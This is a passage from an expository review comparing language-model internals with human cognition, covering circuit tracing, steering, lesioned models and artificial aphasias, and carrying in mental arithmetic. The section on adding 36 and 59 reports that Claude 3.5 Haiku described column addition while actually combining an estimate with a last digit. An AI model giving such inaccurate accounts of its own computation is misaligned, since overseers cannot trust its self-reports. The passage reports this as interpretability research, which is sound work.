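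### Measuring a circuit for agreement

The most detailed account so far comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied Pythia-1b, an open model whose developers also released copies saved during training. They measured the model's preference for one verb over the other as

G = log P(correct verb) − log P(wrong verb).

For "The key to the cabinet", G compares the probabilities of "is" and "are". G averaged 3.48 over the test sentences, which corresponds to the correct verb being about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

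The team narrowed the mechanism down to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons work at the subject, and they respond mainly to plurals. The head moves the information to the end of the text, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. When the researchers replaced the states of this circuit with their averages, G fell to 0.76. They call the proportion lost the circuit's necessity:

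(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%.

They also ran the model on one sentence with the circuit's states taken from its partner, so that "The key to the cabinet" received states from "The keys to the cabinet". G became −2.29, which means that the model now usually preferred "are". A complete reversal would have given −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency is

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

The circuit also worked on sentences unlike those the team used to find it. For example, on sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency was 82%. Nearly the whole effect within the head passes through one of its 256 dimensions. But the circuit is incomplete, since another head carries some of the signal, and the team chose part of the circuit by hand.

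The saved copies show that the model's behaviour had revealed little about its internal workings. Pythia-1b was already 99.0% accurate after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and it ended at 94.8%. Between those points, a different attention head replaced the two that had carried grammatical number, and the model came to need fewer neurons at the subject. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of a smaller model, and none had the same three leading heads at the end as after 2,000 steps.

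Whether the algorithm changed depends on how much detail we use to describe it. If we describe it only as "register the number, move it to the verb, choose the matching form", the model may have used the same algorithm throughout. Only this coarser description can be compared with people, because they have no attention heads.

At that level, however, the match is weak evidence that a model works like a person. Yao and colleagues point out that even a minimal circuit for agreement has to carry out those three steps. A method unlike a person's would therefore need them too.

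How the subject's number reaches the verb is more informative. The LSTM stores the number until the verb, whereas the transformer retrieves it from an earlier position when predicting the verb. Some psychologists think people do something like this retrieval. On their theory, people who reach a verb search their memory for a subject that fits, and sometimes retrieve the wrong noun. This is one reason Futrell and Mahowald see a resemblance between attention and human working memory. But in that theory the verb guides the search, and a language model has to choose the verb before it appears. Neither study of transformers tested a prediction about people that could settle how far the resemblance goes.

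### One step for several constructions

In "What did the boy read?", "what" comes at the start, but we understand it as the thing the boy read. Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty place after "read" a gap. Relative clauses, as in "the book that the boy read", and topicalised sentences, as in "That book, the boy read", also have a filler and a gap. Many linguists treat these as different cases of one structure, but a model could learn a separate rule for each.

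*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether Pythia-6.9B uses shared mechanisms for different filler-gap constructions, such as questions and relative clauses. It used distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the model's activations along which swapping values between sentences changes the output as predicted. If a direction learned from questions also works in relative clauses, the model handles the two at least partly in the same way. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), the study found evidence of a representation shared across seven constructions.

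The sharing was uneven. Common constructions such as questions acted as sources for rarer ones such as topicalisation. The swaps also had stronger effects when both sentences were about living things, or both about non-living ones. A general rule for fillers and gaps would apply equally to common and rare constructions, whether or not the filler refers to something living. The model therefore seems to have learned something between one abstract rule and seven separate rules.

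The human side of this comparison is a linguistic theory. Linguists infer shared structure from which sentences speakers accept, but that doesn't establish that people go through a shared step as they read. An experiment could look for the same unevenness in people, for example by testing whether practice with questions helps with topicalisation more than practice with topicalisation helps with questions.

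### A third way to add 36 and 59

One of our two pupils adds 36 and 59 in columns, and the other rounds. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum and found that it uses neither method. One path through the network estimates the size of the total, while a parallel path works out its last digit. The model combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described adding in columns and carrying the 1.

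If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model can therefore get the right answer without representing a carried 1, as long as its estimate is within 5 of the true total.

This method also weakens the evidence from mistakes. If the estimate is 88, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is also the answer a pupil gets by adding in columns and forgetting the carry. We treated 85 as strong evidence for columns when the only alternative was rounding. It is weaker evidence if a third method can produce the same mistake, because the likelihood ratio depends on which alternatives we compare.

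The model's explanation is a plausible account of how people add, presumably learned from text written by people, but it does not accurately describe the model's own computation. This adds to the doubt about GPT-OSS-120B's longer reasoning on sums with a carry, although that model wrote its reasoning before the answer and so could have used it.

People might also combine an estimate with a last digit, particularly when they check a sum in their heads. The Anthropic study shows that the model's method differs from the one in the model's explanation. It did not test people, so it does not show that people never use a similar method.

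### Problems with two steps

Someone who wants to know when the director of *Cape Fear* was born might think first of Martin Scorsese and then of 1942. If f gives the director of a film and g gives a person's birth year, the answer for a film x is g(f(x)) and the intermediate result is f(x). Such intermediate results fit naturally with theories that describe thought as operations on symbols. But a system could also have learned to go straight from the film to the year.

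In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for intermediate results in several models, mainly Llama 3 3B. They wrote 18 two-step tasks and first found that Llama failed on 20 to 100% of the combined questions whose parts it could answer separately, depending on the task.

To see how it solved the others, they applied the logit lens at each layer and scored the intermediate result by its rank among all possible tokens, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. On questions that asked for the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers. Given "bogus", for instance, a model that works this way would show "authentic" before "auténtico". On questions about films, the director almost never appeared before the birth year.

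For 82% of the examples, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The model therefore seemed to use an intermediate result for some questions and not for others. How often it used one was only weakly related to its accuracy on a task (r² = 0.22), so benchmark accuracy would not show which method it used.

The logit lens shows what researchers can read from a model's internal states, but not whether the model uses that information, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also swapped states between questions. They took a state from a question asking for the opposite of one word in German and put it into a question asking for the opposite of another word in Spanish. For example, the first question might use "philosophical", whose opposite is "practical", and the second might use "bogus". If the state holds "practical" and the model uses it, the Spanish word "práctico" should become a more likely answer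 to the second question.

The results went in that direction. The original answer became less likely, and the Spanish for the source word's opposite became more likely. However, the German answer gained about as much, so the swapped state carried more than the English opposite. The effects were smaller for questions about companies. For sums of the form "add 10, then double", the swap mainly transferred the finished answer, so the experiment gives little reason to think the model used the intermediate results that the logit lens had found in them.

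A missing intermediate result is harder to interpret than one that appears. The logit lens can detect only what a layer represents in roughly the form the model uses for its output, so it could miss the director's name if the layer represents it in some other form. A second decoding method gave broadly similar results, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The model's method varied with the task. For some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to the model's representation of any input gives its representation of the answer. The better this worked for a task, the less often the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65 across tasks). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the model does such tasks in a single step because it learned them well in training, much as a pupil might remember that 6 and 9 make 15 instead of counting up from 6.

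The study did not test people, and it is not obvious what they would do. A film enthusiast may go easily from *Cape Fear* to Scorsese, while someone who has just memorised a list of films and years may not think of him. We would therefore have to ask whether a model "composes as people do" on a particular question, compared with people who have had a particular amount of practice.

### A psychological variable that can be read but not steered

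All these steps help to get a correct answer. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, instead studied a human tendency in choices that have no correct answer. An investor whose shares fall by 100 francs has a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss when she sells them. In earlier experiments, people took more risk after paper losses, perhaps hoping to break even, but less after realised ones. Psychologists explain this "realization effect" by supposing that people keep a mental account, which closes when they realise the loss.

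Walsh and Barkett first asked 25 language models how much they would bet next, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how much risk they would take on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers depended on earlier gains and losses, but not in the human pattern. The models bet more after larger realised losses than after smaller ones, whereas people become more cautious after realised losses. The researchers took the human pattern from published experiments rather than collecting new data.

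They then looked for the distinction inside Gemma 3 4B. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they subtracted the model's average state at layer 18 for paper outcomes from its average state there for realised ones. Moving along the resulting direction should take the model from "paper" towards "realised". The realised version lay further along it in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of the pairs that asked for a bet or a level of risk.

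Prompts one standard deviation further along the direction received bets 84 francs higher on average, mostly because different kinds of prompt differ in both their position along the direction and the bets they receive. After adjusting for the subject of the prompt, the amounts and similar features, the difference fell to 5 francs and was not significant. Within pairs, position and bet size were almost unrelated.

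The decisive test was steering. The researchers added the direction to the model's state at the last token of 648 prompts, at several strengths, and compared the answers with those the model gave without steering. About 480 prompts at each strength gave usable answers both times:

| Push towards "realised" | Mean change in bet (francs) | Mean change in risk (1–5) | Median change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
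| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.01 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.03 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.08 | 0 |

Pushing the model either way along this direction slightly raised the average bet and left the typical answer unchanged. If the model used the direction to decide how much to bet, pushing one way should have raised bets and pushing the other way should have lowered them.

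Gemma may represent the distinction without using it when it decides, but we can conclude this only if we know that the push changed whether the model treated a loss as paper or realised. Walsh and Barkett tried to check this with a positive control, in which they asked the model to label each situation as "paper" or "realised". A working push should have changed those labels a great deal.

In the control, steering changed the model's choices only a little. The model chose "realised" for 14% of the prompts without steering, 20% with steering at +100 and 12% with steering at −100. Its accuracy stayed at 51 to 52%, close to chance. The control also used a slightly different direction from the main experiment, calculated from all the pairs, and some prompts contained the instructions twice.

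There are at least two explanations for the unchanged bets. The model may represent the distinction without using it to choose a bet, or the push may have failed to change the distinction. Walsh and Barkett argue that the push was not simply too weak, because even a weak push should have had opposite effects when applied in opposite directions. But random variation can hide the sign of a small enough effect, so their argument doesn't rule out a push that was too weak.

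When asked directly to label outcomes as paper or realised, Gemma could hardly tell them apart, although researchers could usually do so from its internal states. This suggests that the direction may reflect a broader difference in wording between open and closed situations, as the paper acknowledges, rather than anything like a mental account. The experiment also covers only one layer of one small model. It does not support the claim that Gemma has the human mechanism, but it is only weak evidence that the distinction has no effect on Gemma's choices.

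A stronger experiment would first find an intervention that reliably changes the labels, then test whether it also changes the bets. If only the labels changed, we could be much more confident that the model does not use the distinction in its decision.

### Readable, used and human

There are several reasons why information can be readable in a model without having a visible effect on its behaviour. In the LSTM, most of the units that recorded number stopped recording the subject's number when another noun arrived, so they could not help with distant verbs. In GPT-2, several parts may have carried the same information, so removing one made no difference. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers may have shifted the model's activations along the wrong direction or in the wrong place. A probe would look successful in all three cases. To distinguish them, researchers have to remove possible backups together,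 test sentences on which the candidates would give different answers, and show that the intervention can change something it should change.

The steps with the best causal evidence are also those that are hard to avoid in the task. A model can't reliably choose between "is" and "are" without information about the subject. It doesn't need to distinguish paper losses from realised ones to place a bet, so finding this step in use would have been much stronger evidence of a human-like process, but the search did not find it. There are too few cases to tell whether this pattern is general, but it suggests that researchers should look for steps that people take and that an efficient program would leave out.

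Limits and mistakes can serve the same purpose. Italian grammar does not make the inner verb harder than the outer one, so the shared difficulty in the nested sentences is better evidence about processing than the presence of number units. It is also the only result here for which researchers used a model's mechanism to make a prediction about people and then tested it on people.

### Why outsiders can test only some models

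To swap, remove or steer a model's internal states, researchers need to run the model on a computer they control. They can do this with open-weight models because the developers publish the weights. Companies that keep their weights private usually let outsiders only send and receive text, which is enough for a benchmark but not for an intervention. Researchers face the same limit when they use an open-weight model through an online service. Walsh and Barkett, for example, could prompt hosted models but could not steer them.

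On four of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 49% of the combined questions for which it could answer each part, while the reasoning model o4-mini failed on only 18%. The improvement might come from working out intermediate results more reliably, from extra tools or from something else. They could not investigate which, because OpenAI has not published the weights. Similarly, only Anthropic could trace the addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and outsiders cannot repeat the intervention on the same model.

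As a result, evidence about behaviour and mechanisms mostly comes from different models. The transformers in the intervention studies by outside researchers had at most about 7 billion parameters, while the most impressive matches with human performance often come from much larger models with private weights. We can't assume that a step found in a small model also occurs in a large one, because training rearranged Pythia-1b's circuit without visibly changing its behaviour. Companies could help by running tests that outsiders design, or by giving independent researchers controlled access to internal states. Until they do, any claim that one of their models takes the same steps as a person rests on the model's outputs and whatever the company chooses to publish.

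## Do damaged models fail like people with brain damage?

Neuropsychologists infer how the mind works from which abilities people lose and which they keep after a stroke or brain injury. Researchers can't remove parts of people's brains to see what fails, but they can do this with any part of an open-weight model. Several teams have recently damaged language models to see whether they fail in the same ways as these patients.

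### What a dissociation shows

Suppose a stroke leaves a patient unable to form sentences, although she can still add. Neuropsychologists call this a **single dissociation**. It suggests that forming sentences depends on something that addition doesn't, but forming sentences may also just be harder, so that any damage affects it first. In the same way, a tired pupil gets long sums wrong before short ones, despite using the same method for both.

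If another patient can form sentences but can't add, the two patients show a **double dissociation**. Difficulty alone can't explain this, since each task would have to be harder than the other. Neuropsychologists have often concluded from such pairs that the mind has separate modules for different jobs.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a network has two groups of units, and both groups contribute to both tasks:

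score for sentences = 0.7u + 0.3v

score for sums = 0.3u + 0.7v.

u and v are the proportions of the first and second groups that still work, and the network can do a task if its score for that task is at least 0.5. If it loses 80% of the first group, it scores 0.44 for sentences and 0.76 for sums, so it can add but can't form sentences. If it loses 80% of the second group instead, the two scores swap. The network therefore shows a double dissociation even though every unit serves both tasks.

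*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) recounts 1990s studies of damaged neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice (1991) damaged small trained networks and produced errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people may read a printed word aloud as another with a related meaning. David Plaut and Shallice (1993) then showed that graded damage can produce a double dissociation, in which one damaged network does worse on one task and another does worse on a second, even without separate modules. A double dissociation is therefore evidence that two tasks rely on different parts to different degrees, but the parts may overlap.

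The pattern of lost and spared abilities is weaker evidence about algorithms. A pupil who adds in columns and one who rounds and then corrects could both lose the ability to add but still read. Their mistakes would be more informative, because losing the carry produces different wrong answers from losing the final correction. To learn about an algorithm's steps from damage, we need to compare the specific errors as well as which tasks fail.

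### Units that respond to language

Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same test on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. Each number in a layer's output counts as a unit, so Llama 3 8B, for example, has 131,072 units (32 layers of 4,096 numbers). They picked the units that responded most selectively to sentences.

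In ten models, the team disabled between 0.125% and 1% of the units, choosing either those most selective for language or the same number at random, and measured performance on three language benchmarks. Removing the most selective 0.125%, about 164 units in Llama 3 8B, had a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.8, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations), while removing random units had a small one (d = 0.1). Mistral 7B still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing 1% of its units at random, but wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing the 1% most selective for language.

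The language units also responded much as human language areas do. They responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words and grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words. They responded less to equations and computer code than to ordinary language.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues applied a similar test to 67 features of English syntax in seven open models. They found that different kinds of agreement shared units, and that these units contributed causally to the models' performance.

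A comparison with random units shows that the chosen units matter for language. A dissociation also requires a task the model can still do after the damage. People with damage only in their language areas often keep arithmetic, reasoning and the ability to work out what others think. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, AlKhamissi described the effect of removing a model's language units as very similar to that of a stroke in those areas. But he also asked whether a model that handles images could still identify objects or do mathematics afterwards. A text-only model is hard to test this way because it has to read the question and write the answer, so if it can only write "foolfool", we can't tell whether it can still add.

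Work on single word classes has the same gap. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating "key neurons" for verbs in Llama-3 changed the word class in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. To show a dissociation, researchers would also have to show that removing the verb neurons doesn't affect nouns and that removing the noun neurons doesn't affect verbs.

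### Reasoning and social tasks

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that specialise in reasoning or in thinking about other people's minds. They found evidence of reasoning units in only three of the ten models, and of units for thinking about other people's minds in four.

A larger attempt failed. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five that also process images. To find social units, they compared ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph. Both require keeping track of outdated information, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind. To find mathematical units, they compared hard sums with easy ones.

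Ablating the 1% of units with the strongest response did not do significantly more harm than ablating random units. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the *least* responsive units did the most harm. On all three social benchmarks, ablating the mathematical units did more harm than ablating the social ones.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, got a very different result with a different way of choosing units. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the feed-forward blocks, they calculated

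(activity on one version − activity on the other) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron.

This estimates how much the answer would change if one swapped the neuron's state between the two versions. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, actually replaced their states, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks:

| Neurons taken from | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
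|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are double dissociations, since damage to each set mainly affected its own kind of task. The results most likely conflict with those of Jamaa and colleagues because of how the units were selected. A unit can respond strongly to a story without affecting the answer, just as a probe can read information that a model doesn't use. The ten stories of each kind may also have been too few to pick out the right units.

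Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect topics instead of kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. They found only a division between language and everything else in GPT-2. This check is limited because a method that looks for neurons that contribute to an answer may find little in a model that can't produce the answer. Direct controls for similar wording in the larger models also suggested that vocabulary didn't fully explain the results.

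The human side of the comparison is less certain. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the brain network each should engage, but they note that nobody has directly tested many of these tasks against brain activity.

They suggest that the separation arises because a system doing several kinds of reasoning at once needs separate neurons to stop the computations from interfering with each other. If so, capable systems with quite different algorithms should all develop separate parts, and finding such parts in both brains and models is only weak evidence that they share an algorithm. For example, the neurons for addition could carry digits, or they could combine an estimate of the sum with its last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

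### The case for artificial aphasia

**Aphasia** is an impairment of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak with effort, in short and ungrammatical phrases, but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Two related studies report that damaged models develop similar problems.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token. The team replaced the weights of one expert at a time with random numbers and ranked the experts by how much this lowered scores on tests of meaning and grammar. Then they damaged the highest-ranked experts together.

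Damaging the top 10% for meaning reduced the correlation between the model's and people's judgements of sentence similarity from 0.57 to 0.11. Damaging the top 10% for grammar reduced accuracy on grammatical judgements from 75.4% to 57.4%, where chance is 50%. The team considers the first result close to Wernicke's aphasia and the second close to Broca's aphasia.

The evidence for specialised experts is weak. When the team damaged the 1,024 experts one at a time, the grammar score fell in 1,020 cases. The main results also include only each lesion's effect on the ability it targeted, so they don't establish a double dissociation.

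The evidence that damaged models resemble patients comes mainly from sample answers to one question, how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A patient with Broca's aphasia began "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." The model with grammatical damage wrote "make of a classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". Both answers repeat a word, but the patient's leaves out nearly all the grammar, while the model's repeats one adjective five times.

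The team then kept the damaged experts fixed and retrained the rest of the network, a process they compare to speech therapy. Retraining on everyday dialogues raised grammatical accuracy to 65.4%. Retraining on part of the grammar benchmark raised it to 98.9%. The intact model scored only 75.4%, so the second gain looks more like learning the test than recovering a lost ability.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, used patients' speech to choose which units to damage. They trained copies of OLMoE and of OLMo, a similar model without experts, on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and identified the units that contributed most to this training. They then damaged up to 2% of those units in the original models and tested the models on a text-only version of the Western Aphasia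 Battery, a clinical test that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one score out of 100. Clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8.

The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above that limit. Damaging the chosen units lowered the scores more than damaging random units, and more damage lowered them further. The "Wernicke" lesions did more harm than the "Broca" lesions in OLMoE, but the two kinds led to similar scores in OLMo.

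This is good evidence that the chosen units matter for language, but a single total can't show which kind of aphasia a model resembles. The team also used a classifier to tell Broca-like from Wernicke-like sentences, and it gave the intended label to 80 to 95% of outputs. However, those outputs came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the damaged models. Even if a model can learn to imitate a patient's speech, removing the units involved may not produce the same kind of speech.

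### The same symptoms for people and models

Roll and colleagues compared damaged models with people symptom by symptom. They used five models of about 1 billion parameters and damaged one weight table in one layer at a time, either one of the four in the attention heads or one of the three in the feed-forward block. They set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the table's weights to zero. They made 2,528 lesions and collected 112,426 outputs in response to 20 prompts, which asked the models to describe a scene, repeat a sentence or answer a simple question.

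For comparison, the team took 6,000 samples of human speech from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcripts. They included 1,000 samples from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each text for the presence or absence of each symptom. The table gives the average rate of the 19 symptoms used for the comparison, by category:

| Kind of symptom | People | Damaged models |
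|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| Speech sounds | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops, stock phrases, straying off topic | 15.1% | 32.3% |

The human samples and model outputs differ even more on some individual symptoms. The scorer found trouble retrieving words in 22.2% of the human samples but only 0.3% of the model outputs. It found repetition loops in 43.4% of the model outputs and 10.9% of the human samples.

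Symptoms also combine differently in models than in people. Speech-language pathologists marked symptoms in 306 human texts and 255 model texts. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with only three in the model texts. Fifty human texts fitted the team's rule for a classical aphasia syndrome. None of the model texts did, though about 42 would have at the human rate.

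The symptoms depended slightly on which part of the model the team damaged. Attention lesions caused relatively more problems with fluency and speech sounds, while feed-forward lesions caused relatively more vague or formulaic text. A classifier trained to identify the type of lesion from the symptoms was 55% accurate on a model left out of its training data, where chance is 50%.

### Why a label and a profile can disagree

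Roll and colleagues did find some resemblance to particular types of aphasia. They compared profiles using a score that reflects shape but not overall size and equals 1 when the shapes are identical. Damage to the "key" weights, which help determine how much attention heads take from each earlier position, produced a profile that scored 0.81 against anomic aphasia, in which people mainly have trouble finding words. The best matches for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, both from feed-forward lesions, scored 0.67 and 0.59. Only the match with anomic aphasia remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

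The profile of people *without* aphasia also matched the key lesions, with a score of 0.70, which is higher than the best match for Broca's aphasia. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model has anything like a patient's impairment.

An invented example shows how a damaged model can earn a diagnostic label without being much like a patient. Suppose three symptoms occur at these rates:

| | Short, ungrammatical phrases | Unclear meaning | Repetition loops |
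|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Damaged model | 6% | 2% | 60% |

The model's profile is slightly closer to that of Broca's aphasia than to that of Wernicke's, with distances of 76 and 77, calculated as in representational similarity analysis. But the two types of aphasia are only 64 apart, so the model is further from either of them than they are from each other. In the first two columns, the model has the same proportions as Broca's aphasia at a tenth of the rate, and comparing only those symptoms would make the match look perfect.

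A label is also a crude description of people, since patients with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms. Most of the human texts did not fit a classical syndrome either. The detailed profile is therefore a better test than the label of whether a model fails like a person. It is also closer to the comparison we need to tell algorithms apart, because the two pupils give different wrong answers even if a doctor would diagnose both as unable to add.

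Roll and colleagues take their results as evidence that aphasia symptoms depend on how the human brain works, and wouldn't appear in just any damaged system that uses language. The profiles support this, but less strongly than the large differences suggest, because the models had many of their symptoms before they were damaged. When asked for connected text, intact models showed the symptoms in the last category at an average rate of 32.3%, compared with 33.4% after damage. Problems with meaning went from 4.4% to 4.3%.

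These averages include mild lesions and lesions in the last third of the layers, which had almost no effect, so they don't show what badly damaged models produce. Still, much of the contrast in the first table of symptoms is between people with aphasia and small models that tend to repeat themselves even when undamaged. The team usually had the models always pick the most probable token, which encourages loops. When the models instead picked tokens at random according to probability, with a penalty for repetition, the pattern of symptoms that occurred together also changed, and its correlation with the human pattern fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

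### What text and zeroed weights leave out

The symptoms recorded in the study depend partly on the scorer. The team had validated Gemini's scoring framework against experts on the 561 texts, but other language models did not always agree with Gemini. Gemma 4 gave the same mark as Gemini 93.6% of the time on a smaller set, but Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.46. For a Qwen model, kappa was 0.03. The broad differences between people and models are probably real, since most are large, but the rate of any single symptom is less certain.

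Some symptoms are also hard to see in text. A transcript preserves little of the effort and halting rhythm of Broca's aphasia, so the team left pauses out of the comparison. A model has no speech muscles to control, so an odd string of letters at best loosely resembles a speech error.

Setting weights to zero is a rough substitute for a stroke. A stroke destroys neighbouring tissue regardless of its function, while these lesions removed random weights from one table. Patients' brains also have time to adapt before testing, whereas the models had none. Some of the models' symptoms may come from the unfamiliar states that ablation creates. Roll and colleagues repeated some lesions using the average weight instead of zero and got broadly similar text, but the average was so close to zero that this barely changed the intervention.

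The effects of damage also depend on model size. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, removing a whole weight table from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, perhaps because other layers can do the same work. Symptoms appeared only when the team damaged several layers at once. Removing 25% of the "gate" weights in the feed-forward blocks led to repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for equally severe damage to the "key" weights. The team did not repeat the full comparison with patients for this model.

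Han and colleagues reduced accuracy in much larger models by altering only 0.1% of the neurons, but they searched all layers and picked neurons by their effect on a task. In a large model, the closest counterpart of a damaged brain area may therefore be a set of units scattered across many layers. Damaging one layer at a time could not identify such a set, and a stroke would be unlikely to cause such scattered damage.

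## How to test the same causal claim in people

We invented our two pupils, so we know how they add. With real people, the algorithm is usually a hypothesis too. Geiger and colleagues searched a network for judgements about whether each pair of objects matches. Those steps were the researchers' own hypothesis about how to solve the task, which psychologists also use. The perfect score in the first layer showed that the network follows this algorithm, but not that people do.

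To complete the comparison, researchers have to test the same causal claim in people by changing something. Suppose the claim is that people who add 36 and 59 keep a carried 1 in mind and use it to get the 9 in 95. In a network, researchers can replace the carried 1 with a 0 and see whether the answer becomes 85. They can't do that in a brain, so they have to disturb the person from outside and predict what should go wrong if the claim is true.

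### What researchers can change in a person

**Priming** means giving someone an experience that makes a later response more likely or faster. For example, people who have just solved five sums that need a carry may be more likely to carry a one by mistake in the sixth, and answer 85 instead of 75 for 23 + 52. This error would look like the result of putting a carry into a network. But priming changes how ready people are to take a step rather than the result they are holding in mind, and it can also make them faster or more careful on the whole sum.

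Giving people a **second task** at the same time takes up working memory, the limited store that holds information for a few seconds while they use it. This should disrupt steps that depend on the store more than steps that don't. But the method can't target one item in the store. A task that makes a pupil who adds in columns forget the carried 1 could equally make a pupil who rounds forget the final correction.

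**Brain stimulation** acts on the brain directly. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex beneath it. Researchers can time the pulse precisely, so they could aim for the moment between the units and the tens. They have much less control over what it affects, because it reaches a very large number of neurons involved in many different computations. The method is more like a rough ablation than an interchange intervention, since nobody can shape a pulse to turn a 1 into a 0.

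Researchers can also use a model to **choose the stimuli**. They search for sentences or pictures that the model predicts will produce a particular response, then check whether people respond that way. This changes the stimulus, so any stage of processing between seeing it and responding can contribute to the result.

All four methods are less precise than a swap in a network, so a good experiment needs to predict a specific effect. A second task may disturb attention, memory and speech at once, but if it makes people answer 85 to 36 + 59 much more often than 94 or 97, that suggests they failed to carry the 1.

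### How people lose the carry

According to *The role of working memory in carrying and borrowing* (Imbo, Vandierendonck and Vergauwe, 2006), carrying is hard because a person has to take an extra step to put the carried digit into working memory and then retrieve it later. If they have forgotten the digit by then, they get the answer wrong.

Furst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, tested which part of working memory people need for addition. They gave students three-digit sums with no carry, one carry or two, and asked them to write the answer from right to left. In the second of three experiments, 24 students did these sums while alternately reciting letters and days of the week. If the experimenter said "C, Thursday", the student continued "D, Friday, E, Saturday", with one response every 1.2 seconds. In a comparison condition,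 the students repeated a word at the same rate, which occupies speech but requires no switching between sequences.

The sums stayed on the screen throughout. Repeating a word had little effect, while the alternating task made the students much slower and less accurate, mostly on sums with a carry. Carrying also disturbed the alternating task. The table shows how often students made a mistake in it, including in the third experiment, which tested another 24 students:

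| | No carry | One carry | Two carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 10.5% | 19.6% | 24.7% |
| Third experiment | 15.6% | 25.3% | 33.7% |

Sums with more carries take longer, so the students might have got worse at reciting only because they had been doing it for longer. To check, Furst and Hitch had the third group do the alternating task alone for 15 to 60 seconds. Their error rate averaged 11.8% and did not rise reliably with time.

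The most useful result here is the kinds of mistake the students made. Forgotten carries, such as 245 + 162 = 307 instead of 407, made up 50.7% of all errors in the second experiment and 56.7% in the third. Carries added where none belonged made up only about 10%. Adding two digits may also be harder when their total is above ten, but Furst and Hitch point out that this would not explain why most of the errors were forgotten carries.

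The experiments show how carrying fails, but not that people carry when they are free to choose a method. The students saw the numbers one above the other and had to start with the units, which encourages column addition. It is also unclear what the alternating task disturbs. Furst and Hitch think carrying requires people to resist the habit of going straight to the next column, and that the alternating task weakens this control. They also consider the possibility that people keep a mental marker for the carry but lose it. This second explanation is closer to what a swap changes in a network, because it treats the carry as a stored result.

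Some evidence suggests that people do store the amount to carry. In 175 + 261 + 182, the tens digits add up to 21, so the carry is 2. Imbo and colleagues report that such sums are harder than sums with a carry of 1, especially when people are also doing a demanding second task. But a larger carry comes from a larger column total, which could itself cause the difficulty.

### Using a model to choose sentences

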